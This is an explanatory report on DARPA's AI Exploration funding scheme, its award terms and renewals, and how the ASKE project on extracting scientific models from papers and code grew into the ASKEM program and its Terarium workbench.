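# DARPA AI Exploration projects that grew into full research programs

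## How an AI Exploration award works and how it can lead to a program

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began AI Exploration (AIE) in July 2018 to fund quick, small tests of ideas in artificial intelligence. Under the original terms, a university, company or laboratory could receive up to $1 million and had up to 18 months to find out whether an idea was feasible. DARPA hoped that some of these tests would lead to full-size research programs. The clearest example is the first AIE project, Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE), which DARPA followed with a 42-month program called ASKEM.

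DARPA is the part of the US defense department that looks for new technology early, while the risk of failure is still high. It has no laboratories. Its program managers, who usually serve for a few years, propose research topics, defend them before the agency's leadership and oversee the outside teams that do the work, which DARPA calls performers. A full program is a large commitment for an untried idea. It typically runs for about four years, with its own budget and evaluation, and DARPA usually invites proposals through a Broad Agency Announcement (BAA), an open solicitation written for that program alone. For example, DARPA held an information day for *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) in May 2026, then posted the solicitation in June.

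### From topic call to signed agreement

The AIE rules come from DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018), which was posted on July 20, 2018 and stayed open for a year. DARPA accepted proposals only through separate calls issued under the announcement, each on a single topic, which it named AIE opportunities. Each call stayed open for at least 30 days, rather than the 45 that federal purchasing rules normally require, because those rules do not apply to AIE awards.

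The reason is that every AIE award is an Other Transaction (OT), a flexible agreement that Congress lets the defense department use for prototypes. The two sides can negotiate its clauses, and the performer escapes the government's cost accounting standards. In return, the law demands that a project meet at least one of four conditions:

- a nonprofit research institution or a "nontraditional" defense contractor (roughly, a firm that has not held a fully regulated defense contract in the past year) takes a significant part;
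- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- the agency's senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

A university will usually meet the first condition just by taking part. A large defense company working alone would normally have to pay a third of the cost. The $1 million ceiling includes that share, so the government would contribute at most about $667,000.

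DARPA wanted to make awards within 90 days of publishing a call. To save time, it required proposers to use fixed templates and provided a model agreement. If proposers didn't comment on the agreement's terms, DARPA assumed they accepted them in principle. Reviewers judged each proposal on its own merits, looking first at the science, then at relevance to DARPA's mission, and last at price. They could exclude work that someone had already finished or funded. DARPA warned that the money for each call was limited, so even a good proposal might not be funded.

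Peter Highnam, then DARPA's deputy director, told reporters in 2019 that teams would have 30 days to respond and DARPA would then have 60 days to make the award. He thought the pace would suit universities in particular. A graduate student could join a proposal and have money and new equipment within three months of starting a master's degree, according to a press account reproduced in *DARPA’s ‘AI Next’ Program Bearing Fruit* on the blog Asymmetric Dialogue.

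### Two phases at a fixed price

Every proposal had to cover two phases. Phase 1 was a feasibility study of about 3 to 9 months. Phase 2, a proof of concept lasting another 9 to 15 months, was an option that DARPA could decline. The agency expected the two phases together to take no more than 18 months.

Proposers priced both phases at the start and kept the offer open for 365 days, so DARPA could either commit to both at once or wait for Phase 1 results before buying Phase 2. DARPA reserved the right to continue with all, some, one or none of the teams after Phase 1, depending on technical performance and available funds, so a team that stopped there had not necessarily failed.

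The agreement set a fixed payment for each milestone, and DARPA paid it when the team completed the work. If the work cost more than planned, the team had to cover the difference. The team generally kept ownership of its software and data, and the government took a license to use them.

The maximum award of $1 million, spread over 18 months, is about $55,000 a month before overhead, computing and travel. That is enough for a handful of researchers, but not for much independent testing or for building a system that outsiders can use every day.

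### What DARPA wants to learn

DARPA described the goal of an AIE project as "determining feasibility and clarifying whether the area is ready for increased investment". One team's success or failure cannot show whether a whole area of research is ready, so DARPA expected to make several awards. A program manager can then compare different approaches to one problem before asking for a larger budget.

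Highnam drew the same connection when the scheme opened, but only as a possibility. In DARPA's *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), he said that, where the agency succeeded, "individual projects could lead to larger research and development programs".

The early calls concerned "third wave" AI, DARPA's term for systems that would adapt to changing situations and explain themselves. In the agency's scheme, first-wave systems follow hand-written rules, and second-wave systems learn statistical patterns from data. Highnam told reporters in 2019 that DARPA did not yet know what the third wave would look like, which is a fair reason to fund many small projects before any large one.

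AIE adapted a fast process called Disruptioneering, which DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, one of the agency's technical offices, was already using. AIE extended that model to the whole agency for AI topics. DARPA's *Disruptioneering acquisition technique to make awards in fewer than 120 days* defines Disruptioneering as a way to validate an emerging technology before making a larger investment in prototyping.

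The legal authority behind these agreements covers prototypes, which makes it a somewhat awkward fit for research of this kind. The 2018 announcement therefore also had to describe AIE as research that leads to a prototype. DARPA interpreted the word broadly enough to include a proof of concept or a pilot. Still, AIE ended up with two aims, to reach a judgment about a field and to produce a working prototype, and each has its own kind of follow-up.

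### Extending an agreement or opening a program

If a team finishes Phase 2 with a successful proof of concept and a deliverable prototype is within reach, DARPA may modify the team's existing agreement to pay for further development, fabrication and delivery. The law also permits DARPA to award the same team a follow-on production contract if the team has completed the whole prototype project and the original agreement allowed for such a contract.

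To open a full program, the program manager makes the case for a larger investment in the topic, DARPA publishes a new solicitation, and everyone competes again. Teams from the AIE effort have a head start because they have results to show and know what the program manager is looking for. But they aren't guaranteed a place, and a newcomer may beat them. A program can therefore grow out of an AIE effort even if none of the original performers takes part in it, and an AIE performer can receive more money without the effort leading to a program.

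In its 2018 announcement, DARPA wrote that there were "currently no follow-on acquisitions planned" after the two phases, but added that the government might extend an agreement. The announcement sets no test that an AIE effort must pass to become a program, and it reserves no budget for efforts that do well. Program managers and the people who approve their proposals use their own judgment to decide which efforts become programs.

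### How much DARPA spent

In September 2018, two months after launching AIE, DARPA announced a campaign of more than $2 billion for new and existing AI work. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* describes AIE as a key component of the campaign. It is harder to establish how much of the money went to AIE.

The figure in circulation comes from Highnam, who said, according to the 2019 press account, that DARPA had awarded about $50 million since the previous September. The context suggests that he meant AIE awards. With a ceiling of $1 million each, that would be at least 50 awards in under a year. The figure deserves some caution because it is a round number from a conversation with reporters, paraphrased by a journalist, and the accessible copy of the article is a blog's repost. The same account gives the length of an award as 18 months to two years, but the written limit is 18 months.

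It is plausible as an order of magnitude. In a later talk reported by MeriTalk, Highnam put the whole AI Next campaign at about $400 million a year and named "exploring ahead" as one of its three classes of work. On those numbers, the first AIE awards came to about an eighth of one year's spending. The rest of the portfolio was much more conventional. By mid-2019 DARPA had also issued ten BAAs for multi-year AI programs.

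### Renewals since 2018

DARPA renewed the scheme in August 2019 and several times after that, each time under a new announcement number, but kept the basic design. Cooper (2023), in *DARPA Releases Program Announcement for AI Exploration Initiative*, reported that the August 2023 version, DARPA-PA-23-04, still had 30-day calls, OT agreements and a focus on the third wave. The funding ceiling was also unchanged. Sweetspot's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)*, a summary of the 2023 documents, gives it as $1 million for the two phases together, including any cost share. US consumer prices had risen by about a fifth since 2018, so the same award bought noticeably less research.

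Some of the topics now came from outside the agency. In summer 2023, DARPA held two workshops called AI Forward, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government suggested new directions for trustworthy AI. Their ideas fed into the next AIE calls, according to DARPA's description, which Granted AI reproduces.

DARPA posted the most recent announcement, DARPA-PA-25-03, on December 5, 2024. SamSearch's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024) lists it as closed since December 4, 2025, and no successor seems to have followed. The short public notice does not name an award ceiling. Granted AI's listing, *Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)*, still gives 18 months to establish feasibility.

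The notice, which OrangeSlices AI reprints, shows two changes. DARPA dropped the phrase "third wave" from its short description and instead asked what the AI of the future could be. It also tightened the timetable. In 2018, the agency could drop a proposer if the two sides failed to agree within a reasonable time. Under the newer terms, each call sets a date no more than 90 days after posting, and DARPA may drop the proposer if both parties have not signed by then. For a university with a slow contracts office, the deadline is probably the more important change.

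### CLARA belongs to another scheme

DARPA's 2026 call for high-assurance AI, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), seeks ways to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists funding of up to $2 million per project, with a first phase of 15 months and an optional second phase of 9 months. CLARA has the same structure as an AIE award and is in the same field, so a reader could easily mistake its funding limit for a doubling of the AIE ceiling.

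But CLARA is not an AIE opportunity. In its answers to proposers' questions, DARPA (2026) identifies CLARA's parent document as DARPA-PA-25-07, the *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering* (2025). The Defense Sciences Office sets a separate budget limit for each call under this announcement. Another call, *Cathode Advancements in Science and Technology for Oxygen Resistance (CASTOR)*, concerns satellite engine parts and has a limit of $900,000. CLARA's $2 million limit therefore applies only to CLARA and is not evidence of a change in AIE.

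The Disruptioneering announcement has almost the same statement of purpose as the 2018 AIE announcement, including the test of whether an area is ready for increased investment. It allows 120 days to make an award, compared with 90 under AIE. CLARA accepted proposals until April 2026, four months after the last AIE announcement closed, so DARPA has continued to explore AI topics this way without the AIE label.

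### Other short awards at DARPA

Several DARPA offices now have similar schemes. In October 2025, the Defense Sciences Office advertised a Pitch Day to fund short efforts "with the potential to grow into groundbreaking new DARPA programs" (SAM Daily, 2025). Another scheme, Advanced Research Concepts, pays for individuals to spend most of their time on one high-risk question. It aims to assess the impact of further investment, according to HigherGov.

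DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, which works on battlefield systems, gives the clearest account of how a small study can lead to a large program. In its *Strategic Technology Office-wide Innovation Solutions Opening Announcement* (2025), open until October 2027, the office says it will typically give priority to short exploratory projects, such as analytical studies or proof-of-concept experiments, that "inform new program ideas". Applicants start with a three-page abstract and can propose their own topics, whereas an AIE call sets the topic in advance.

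According to the office, an ideal study helps a program manager answer some of the Heilmeier questions, a short list that George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the 1970s, drew up for judging proposed programs. The office highlights three: why the approach should succeed, what the risks are, and what difference success would make. A feasibility study can supply evidence on the first two. The third depends much more on who would use the result and what they do now, and a team with a year and a half and a small budget may never reach a real user.

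## The first effort: extracting scientific models from papers and code

The equations and parameter values of a scientific model are usually in a computer program, while the reasons for choosing them are in papers, manuals and the memory of whoever wrote the program. DARPA funded the ASKE teams to build software that would read the code and the papers, help a scientist change the model, and produce a program that runs.

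The code alone can be hard to work with. Mulwad, Crapo and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Creation and Human-assisted Curation of Computable Scientific Models*, point to two public libraries, one with nearly 400 models of the Earth's surface and the other with more than 800 social and biological models. Each contains code in at least eight programming languages, from Fortran 77 to Python. Many of the rules that keep a model correct are only habits. *A Compositional Framework for Scientific Model Augmentation* (Halter, Herlihy and Fairbanks, 2019) gives the example of a programmer who starts the name of every time variable with "t_". If a colleague breaks that rule, the program may still run but give a wrong answer.

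Updating a model is slow for the same reasons. In the early months of COVID-19, scientists kept changing their minds about how the virus spread, and modelers had to keep up. According to DARPA's *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM)* (2021), the solicitation for the program that followed ASKE, modifying a model's code, testing and debugging it, and validating the result could take weeks even in the best cases.

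### The August 2018 call

DARPA published the call on August 17, 2018 and gave proposers a month to respond. DARPA's *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE)* (2018) offered each team up to $300,000 for a six-month feasibility study and then up to $700,000 for a 12-month proof of concept, together the full AIE allowance. Joshua Elliott was the program manager. The call had two technical areas, and each proposal could address only one.

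The first, machine-assisted curation, covered the model itself. Teams had to extract the model's meaning from code, documentation and papers, compare the model with independent ones in the same field, and generate new code after someone changed it. For their test case, they had to choose an open-source model that was widely used in the field and had both well-documented and undocumented code.

The second area, machine-assisted inference, was about using models to answer questions. An expert might ask what will happen next, what would have happened under a different policy, or how much of a treatment would give the best result. The software would have to turn the question into settings for the model, run it, and explain the answer in readable language.

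DARPA hoped that such systems would eventually generate and test their own hypotheses. The press picked up on that part of the call. Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants AI to Take Over the Scientific Process* described software that would more or less act as its own scientist, which was a lot to expect from such a small award.

The required milestones were more practical. Teams had to release their first code in month 5, propose evaluation metrics in month 9, report their performance against alternative methods in month 13, and give a live demonstration in month 15. The call set no common test or target score, so each team chose its own field, reference model and, to a large extent, measure of success. This suits an early exploration, but it makes the teams' results hard to compare, and comparing approaches was one reason to fund several teams.

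### A small example: adding deaths to an epidemic model

The standard textbook model of an epidemic shows what the software had to do. It divides a population into people who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R), and three equations give the rate at which each group changes:

- dS/dt = −βSI
- dI/dt = βSI − γI
- dR/dt = γI

Here β measures how easily the infection passes from one person to another, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. With 990 susceptible and 10 infected people, β = 0.0005 and γ = 0.1 per day, the model gives about 5 new infections (0.0005 × 990 × 10 = 4.95) and 1 recovery a day.

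The software first has to find these equations in a program, where they may be surrounded by code that loads data and draws charts. A parser breaks the program into its parts, and a set of rules picks out the parts that do the calculations. At this point the software can establish that a variable called S falls by beta × S × I, but not that S stands for people.

Next, the software searches the code comments and the accompanying paper for descriptions of the variables. A phrase such as "recovery rate γ" is easy to match to a variable named "gamma" but much harder to match to one named "k2".

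The software can then store the model as a diagram instead of a list of equations. *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling* (Libkind, Baas and colleagues, 2022) uses a Petri net, which has circles for the groups and squares for the processes that move people between them. Infection takes in one susceptible and one infected person and returns two infected people. Recovery takes in one infected person and returns one recovered person. To model a fatal disease, a scientist adds a circle for the dead (D) and a square for death, which moves people from the infected group (I) to D at a rate δ.

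The last job is to turn the diagram back into equations and code. The software multiplies each process's rate by the size of every group that enters it. The equations for S and R stay the same, and the other two become:

- dI/dt = βSI − γI − δI
- dD/dt = δI

If δ is 0.01 per day, the model now gives 0.1 deaths a day, and the number of infected people grows by 3.85 a day instead of 3.95.

A programmer could make this change by hand in a few minutes, but would also have to add a fourth starting value and correct any other code that expects three groups. The work grows quickly as the model gets larger. If the scientist splits the population into ten age bands, the four equations become 40, and infection can pass between 100 pairs of bands. In the diagram, the split is still a fairly local change, and the software updates the equations to match.

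Different ASKE teams worked on different parts of this sequence. A team at the Georgia Tech Research Institute focused on changing models and regenerating code, using a package called SemanticModels. The team's 2019 paper describes adding a "dead" state to a small simulation in which people catch a disease, recover and may lose their immunity. The paper credits a DARPA agreement without naming ASKE, but Christine Herlihy, one of its three authors, lists it on a project page titled *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE)*.

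Halter, Patterson and colleagues then built models from reusable parts in *Compositional Scientific Computing with Catlab and SemanticModels* (2020). They joined an infection part to a recovery part to make the textbook model, then replaced the recovery part with one that included deaths. Because both versions used the same infection part, the software could show exactly where they differed. The team also joined parts into a model of malaria passing between people and mosquitoes, and the software generated a working simulation of it. These examples convincingly demonstrate the method on small models, but neither paper measures how much time the software saves a working modeler.

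### What other teams built and measured

General Electric's research arm, GE Research, published the most detailed measurements. Its team tested its software on eight small Java programs and 63 web pages from a NASA site that teaches undergraduates about hypersonic flight. The software had to find the calculations in the programs and the equations in the pages, then turn both into Python code with an explanation of each variable. ASKE paid for the work, according to the paper by Mulwad and colleagues.

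The software found all 132 relevant calculations in the Java code but did much worse at working out what they meant. The team tried to link variables in two of the programs to descriptions on the matching web pages, and the software got three out of eight right. The programs had few comments and often used different variable names from the pages.

Equations in plain text were easier to extract. Measured against 358 equations the team had listed by hand, 89% of what the software extracted was correct, and it found 92% of what it should have found, averaged over the pages. The software failed much more often when turning equations into code. Of the 374 pieces of text it took for equations, 98 produced no code. The other 276 produced 374 Python functions, because one equation can be solved for several variables. An expert judged 256 of those functions correct, which is 68%, although the paper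 reports 77.7%.

So a person would still have to check every function, and the GE team designed its system for that. It showed the user each extracted equation in a restricted form of English and highlighted whatever was missing. The test material was also fairly easy, since equations written for undergraduates are simpler than those in a research model.

ASKE also funded the University of Arizona's AutoMATES, which was aimed at large Fortran programs that simulate crops, a harder kind of material. *AutoMATES* (Pyarelal, Valenzuela-Escárcega and colleagues, 2020) describes a translator for the Fortran code, an image-recognition system that finds equations in PDFs and rewrites them as text, and a reading system that collects definitions of variables from papers. The results feed into one network that links each calculation to its variables and their descriptions.

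The team used this network to compare two methods of estimating how much water a field loses to the air. The software identified which variables both methods used and which only one used. It also found that one of the methods was most sensitive to the combination of maximum temperature and sunlight. Both results would be useful to a scientist choosing between models.

However, the paper is an early report. The translator handled much of Fortran but not yet all of it, and the team was still evaluating its equation reader. The researchers made the paper's main illustration of a fully linked model by hand to show what they were aiming for. They gave no overall accuracy score.

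Harvard Medical School's team worked mainly from papers instead of code. Its ASKE project was the Ecosystem of Machine-Maintained Models with Automated Analysis (EMMAA), which Bachman and Gyori (2020) describe as a response to the roughly 3,000 biomedical articles published every day. EMMAA reads new articles, extracts statements such as "protein A activates protein B", and adds them to models of particular diseases. It then checks whether each model can explain known experimental results.

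A check of this kind might test whether a model can explain how one protein, BRAF, increases the activity of another, MAPK1. EMMAA searches for a chain of causes from the first to the second. EMMAA's 2019 *ASKE Month 11 Milestone Report* describes four versions of the check. The loosest accepts any chain of links, while the strictest also considers the chemical state that each protein must be in before a reaction can happen. The models generally passed the most checks in the loosest version and the fewest in the strictest. A pass means that EMMAA has found a possible explanation, which may still be wrong.

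### The 50-fold and 8-fold speedups

DARPA reported ASKE's headline results in its December announcement of the effort's successor, *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Development of Scientific Models* (2021). In it, Elliott said that ASKE had demonstrated a "50x speedup" over the best manual methods in extending an existing epidemic model with more states and dimensions. He said that researchers could also use the same tools to create a new model in a different field eight times faster than with current procedures.

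The announcement does not give the hours for either method, the number of people who took part, or whether the results were equally accurate. It also does not identify the models, the team that did the work, the field in which the 8-fold gain occurred, or who did the timing. No fuller account seems to be public. The call had required teams to measure their own systems against alternatives, so the figures may come from the teams. Elliott, who reported them, had led ASKE and was presenting the larger program that followed.

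A 50-fold gain is plausible for the kind of task he described. Adding states and age groups by hand is repetitive, and generating code from a diagram helps most with that kind of work. But coding is only part of an update, because the modeler also has to find the right data and check that the new model is good. If an update takes ten working days and two are spent changing the code, a 50-fold speedup in coding reduces the total to just over eight days.

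The 8-fold figure is probably the more useful of the two for judging whether the area deserved a full program, because it suggests the tools could work outside epidemiology. But the announcement gives less detail about it than about the other figure.

It is unclear whether the teams reached either figure within the original 18 months. ASKE was due to end around April 2020, but EMMAA's *ASKE Reports* also lists reports for an extension called ASKE-E, which ran for at least 12 months. The 2021 announcement describes ASKE as an AIE effort of the usual length and mentions neither the extension nor its cost.

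### Applying the tools to COVID-19

The pandemic gave the teams an urgent use for their tools, which they had been testing on epidemic models from the start. Research groups around the world were publishing hundreds of models, and officials had little way to tell which ones suited their own area.

Galois, a software research company, worked on this problem with government officials. According to DARPA, Galois adapted national models to local conditions, using data on a community's population, geography and behavior. Local planners could then see which models best estimated how many intensive-care beds and ventilators they would need.

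Galois' own account, *COVID-19*, says the company's tools came partly from ASKE and partly from World Modelers, another DARPA program. Galois hoped to give policymakers answers in hours or days instead of weeks or months. Neither account names the places involved, reports how accurate the adapted models were or describes a decision that changed because of them. The work shows that planners were interested in such a tool, but not how much it helped them.

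Harvard's team set up an EMMAA model of COVID-19 that drew on about 100,000 papers. At the start of the extension, the team added a new batch of reported drug effects from a database run by MITRE, a nonprofit that works for the US government. EMMAA's *ASKE-E Month 1 Milestone Report* records that the number of effects to explain rose from 1,839 to 2,641, and the number EMMAA could explain from 1,643 to 2,398.

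The score of about 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model built from so many papers has so many links that it will often contain some path between a drug and the disease. The reported effects were also already believed to be real, so the score does not measure how often EMMAA would "explain" an effect that did not exist. Users could correct bad extractions by hand, and EMMAA's *ASKE-E Month 6 Milestone Report* describes a new page for tracking those corrections.

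The team later loaded a smaller model, the COVID-19 Disease Map, which a group of experts had built by hand. After the team added drugs and their targets, EMMAA could explain 463 of the reported drug effects and 10 results from laboratory screening, according to EMMAA's *ASKE-E Month 9 Milestone Report*. One of the 10 was that the drug nafamostat stops the virus from multiplying, which EMMAA traced to a human protein that helps the virus enter cells. The report also acknowledges that simulating the whole of the larger COVID-19 model made little sense, and the team had begun extracting smaller parts that could run. EMMAA could therefore suggest how a drug might work long before it could predict the size of the effect.

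DARPA's announcement says the Harvard team and its partners used ASKE tools to draw up lists of drugs for laboratory experiments, with "positive early results" for vitamin D and the compound MDL-28170. The announcement gives no details of the experiments.

Vitamin D drew plenty of clinical interest. NICE, which issues clinical guidance for England's health service, published a 78-page review of it as a COVID-19 treatment, *Evidence review for vitamin D* (2022). Vitamin D did not become a standard treatment for the disease.

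MDL-28170 blocks enzymes that coronaviruses can use to enter cells, and laboratory evidence from outside ASKE supports it. In a 2021 drug screen, *Identification of Plitidepsin as Potent Inhibitor of SARS-CoV-2-Induced Cytopathic Effect*, it halved the virus's effect on cells at 0.14 micromolar, compared with 2.16 for remdesivir, an antiviral that doctors were already giving to patients. But results in cells don't show that a drug will work in people. The paper listed MDL-28170 as pre-clinical, and no trial in COVID-19 patients seems to have followed.

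Researchers had already found that MDL-28170 worked against the first SARS virus in monkey cells, according to a 2023 review, *Antitarget, Anti-SARS-CoV-2 Leads, Drugs, and the Drug Discovery–Genetics Alliance Perspective*. *Beyond the vaccines* (2022) reports that a separate screen of 12,000 compounds also found it active against the COVID-19 virus. A system that reads the literature should find a compound with that history. It is unclear from DARPA's announcement whether the ASKE tools suggested the compound before or after virologists began testing it against COVID-19.

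## The program that followed: what ASKEM added and what it achieved

ASKE produced separate tools. Arizona's tool could translate much of a Fortran program, Harvard's could turn papers into a model, and Georgia Tech's could take an epidemic model apart and rebuild it. A scientist updating a model may need all of these. In December 2021 DARPA opened ASKEM to join such tools into one system and test it against people doing the same work by hand. The program's web page, *ASKEM*, describes it as building on ASKE. Joshua Elliott, who had run ASKE, became ASKEM's program manager.

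### Four technical areas instead of two

DARPA's solicitation divided the 42 months into two phases of 21 months each. As with an AIE award, the second phase was an option that DARPA could decline. Phase 1 focused on making models more accurate, faster to build and easier to maintain. Phase 2 would add larger models and more scientific fields.

Teams in the first technical area would extract models from papers and code, and teams in the second would compare, combine and change models. ASKE teams had already worked on both tasks.

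The third area covered simulators, DARPA's word for the whole procedure of using a model. In the textbook epidemic example, the model is a set of three equations. The simulator finds the infection and recovery rates that best match recorded cases, checks the fit, and runs the equations many times to produce a range of forecasts. ASKE's second area had dealt with some of this, but ASKEM made it a separate line of work with its own targets.

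The fourth area was a workbench, a single software application in which a scientist could use all the teams' tools. DARPA planned several awards in each of the other areas but only one for the workbench. It barred the workbench team from working in the other three areas, even as a subcontractor, presumably so that the team would have no tools of its own to favor.

DARPA also wanted users to be able to trace a forecast back to its assumptions and the papers behind them. It said that dozens of simulators had appeared in early 2020 with designs that outsiders could not inspect.

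ASKEM's second subject, after epidemics, was space weather, the effect of the sun's activity on the upper atmosphere and the space around the Earth. Space weather can change satellites' orbits and disrupt radio signals. It was a good choice for testing whether the tools would generalize, because a simple epidemic model counts people in a few groups, while the upper-atmosphere models DARPA named calculate conditions such as temperature and wind at points around the globe. For Phase 2, DARPA suggested linking models of different parts of the system, or moving to new subjects such as wildfire prevention and cancer.

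### Tests against manual work

Each ASKE team had largely chosen its own measure of success. For ASKEM, DARPA planned to bring in evaluators from a federally funded research center, a nonprofit that does research for the government. The evaluators would design the tests, supply the material and measure how long the work took without ASKEM's tools.

The schedule had five rounds of evaluation. The first two, in months 6 and 12, were two-week events for testing individual tools. In month 6, for example, the evaluators would extract equations from code and publications by hand, and the performers would then do the same task with their software. In the last three rounds, in months 18, 31 and 40, the evaluators would test the complete system by solving problems with and without the workbench.

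The early tests had an obvious weakness because the developers would be operating their own tools and would know how to avoid the parts that failed. DARPA expected the eventual users to be scientists, graduate students and military modeling groups, so the later rounds were a better guide to practical value.

One proposed test was much harder than a comparison with manual work. DARPA wanted ASKEM's COVID-19 forecasts for one to four weeks ahead to beat those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) every week, and to improve over time. The CDC's forecast combined the predictions of many research groups, and combined forecasts are difficult to beat because the errors of individual models partly cancel out.

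### What DARPA had measured in ASKE

The solicitation includes a table comparing ASKE's results on 12 measures other than accuracy with the targets for each phase of ASKEM. The table is the most useful public record of what DARPA knew when it committed to the larger program.

| Measure | ASKE result | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup in extracting an accurate model | not measured | 10x | 50x |
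| Speedup in extending or modifying a model | 10x | 50x | over 200x |
| Speedup in creating a simulator | not measured | 50x | over 200x |
| Extraction speedup after hand-off to a new owner | not measured | 10x | 50x |
| Modification speedup after hand-off | not measured | 10x | 50x |
| Simulator speedup after hand-off | not measured | 10x | 50x |
| Scientific domains supported | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Mathematical frameworks supported | 2 | 4 | 6 |
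| Types of simulator component supported | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| Variables in an extracted model | tens | hundreds | thousands |
| Components the software can join or separate | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Simulator configurations explored automatically | not measured | 100 | 1,000 |

Six of the 12 have no ASKE result. DARPA had some idea of how widely the tools applied and how large a model they could handle, but the table gives a speedup for only one task, extending an existing model. It omits the 8-fold speedup DARPA announced that month for creating a model in a different field, and gives no timing for extraction, the task ASKE is named for.

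The three hand-off measures concern the knowledge lost when the person who wrote a model leaves, a problem ASKE was meant to address. To measure them, someone has to build a model and give it to someone new to it to work on. That is hard to do in a short effort while teams are still building their tools.

The table listed neither ASKE results nor targets for accuracy. DARPA left the evaluators to define the measures at the first test event and promised to add targets later. Proposers therefore wrote their bids knowing how much faster the work had to become, but not how good the resulting models had to be.

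The speedups are also less precise than they look, because DARPA defines each one as a broad band. "10x" means a job that took days to weeks now takes hours to days, "50x" means one that took weeks to months now takes hours to days, and "over 200x" means one that took years, or was impractical, now takes days to weeks. A team could move from one band to the next by choosing a larger job.

DARPA illustrates ASKEM's targets for model size with an epidemic model that has four disease states, eight demographic groups and 50 US states, or 4 × 8 × 50 = 1,600 variables. ASKE's tools had extracted models with tens of variables.

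### The 10x and 50x figures

DARPA posted the solicitation on December 2, 2021. Its press release four days later put ASKE's speedup in extending an epidemic model at 50x, while the solicitation's table gives 10x for extending or modifying a model. Neither document mentions the other figure, and DARPA does not seem to have explained the difference.

The discrepancy matters because 50x was also ASKEM's target for the end of Phase 1. If the press release is right, ASKE had already reached that target on at least one model before ASKEM began, whereas the table's figure would leave ASKEM a fivefold improvement to make. The table's figure is safer to cite because it comes with a definition, though a loose one, and because DARPA used it to set targets for the teams it was about to fund.

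### More than two years between the efforts

With a planned start of November 1, 2018, ASKE was due to end around April 2020. DARPA issued the ASKEM solicitation about 19 months after that and announced the teams nine months later, in September 2022.

Work continued between ASKE and ASKEM, as Harvard's ASKE-E extension shows. In November 2020, seven months after ASKE's planned end, *Towards a Paradigm for Visual Modeling* (Husain, 2020) still described the program as ongoing. Husain's employer, the Toronto software company Uncharted, was then building a prototype that let scientists explore, run and eventually compare models from the COVID-19 literature. One example was CHIME, a model that hospitals used to plan for patients. The prototype was a forerunner of the workbench that DARPA later asked for in ASKEM.

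At least one team also received more than the standard AIE award. In an undated notice, Galois announced $2.7 million for AMIDOL, its ASKE project on modeling pandemics in real time, which was entering a third phase. The notice doesn't make clear whether that amount was for the third phase alone, but either way the project received well over the AIE ceiling. DARPA may have extended the team's agreement after the usual two phases.

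Some teams worked for at least two and a half years before DARPA opened the competition, and a pandemic had meanwhile made their subject unexpectedly urgent. ASKE is therefore a less clear example of a quick, cheap test than DARPA's press release suggests.

### Who carried on

DARPA allowed just over nine weeks for full proposals, about twice as long as it had for ASKE. The solicitation linked to ASKE's public outputs, so newcomers could see what the earlier teams had made.

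The list of winners in DARPA (2022) has nine teams, several of them with a history in ASKE:

- The University of Arizona, home of AutoMATES, returned to work on extraction with the company Lum.ai and two other partners.
- Harvard Medical School, which had built EMMAA, won a place in the modeling area.
- The University of Florida led the other modeling team. James Fairbanks, who had worked on the Georgia Tech software, had moved there.
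- Uncharted won the workbench, with a smaller company called Jataware.

The University of Pittsburgh, which joined the simulator area, also had a connection to ASKE. *Probabilistic Relational Agent-based Models* (2019), by Pittsburgh's Paul Cohen, acknowledges ASKE funding for a method of simulating similar people in groups instead of one by one.

Most of the apparent newcomers were in the simulator area. Julia Computing worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology there, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory worked with the research group Basis and the University of Texas at Austin. Galois and GE Research, both ASKE performers, are not on the list. The announcement does not indicate whether they applied.

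Uncharted's contract was worth about 19 times the AIE ceiling. Shephard Media's *DARPA picks Canadian firm for AI-based modelling research project* reports that the contract was worth $19.3 million and that DARPA had received 29 offers under the solicitation. Over 42 months, that comes to roughly $460,000 a month, compared with about $55,000 for a full AIE award. Multiplying the figure by nine to estimate the cost of the program would probably give too high a number, because Uncharted had to integrate everyone else's work and probably needed more money than most.

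### The Terarium workbench

Uncharted called its workbench Terarium. According to the DARPA ASKEM program's documentation, *Integrated HMI System*, non-programmers can use Terarium through menus and forms, and experts can write their own code in the same place.

A user might start by uploading two papers on COVID-19. Terarium extracts a model from each, perhaps the three-group textbook model from one and a version with exposed, hospitalized and dead groups from the other. The user places both models on a canvas and connects them to boxes that perform the next steps. One box can split a model by age or location. Another adjusts a model's parameters to fit data, and one of the documentation's examples uses COVID-19 records from Los Angeles County.

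The user can then ask how a higher vaccination rate would affect hospital admissions, or have the software search for a policy that meets a goal. A component called Funman checks results against common-sense rules and looks for physically impossible predictions. Terarium can also run several models together to reduce forecast error. The canvas keeps a record of each step, so a colleague can see how the user reached the result.

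Terarium brings together most of what DARPA asked for in the four technical areas, an advance on ASKE's separate demonstrations. But the main examples in its documentation are still epidemic models of modest size. They show that the parts work together, but not whether the software handled thousands of variables or eight scientific domains.

### Language models arrived midway

DARPA wrote the ASKEM solicitation a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and announced the teams two months before its release. DARPA had asked for specialized tools to find equations, link them to definitions and translate code. Large language models could soon do a fair part of this without special training.

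Uncharted built them into the workbench. By October 2024, the platform's AI could turn the equations in a scientific paper back into a working model, according to *AI and LLM-Assisted Scientific Modeling in Terarium* (Crouch, 2024). A language model also wrote code from a user's instructions and extracted concepts from papers to help describe models and data. Users need a key for OpenAI's paid service to install Terarium, so part of a DARPA-funded system depends on an outside commercial product.

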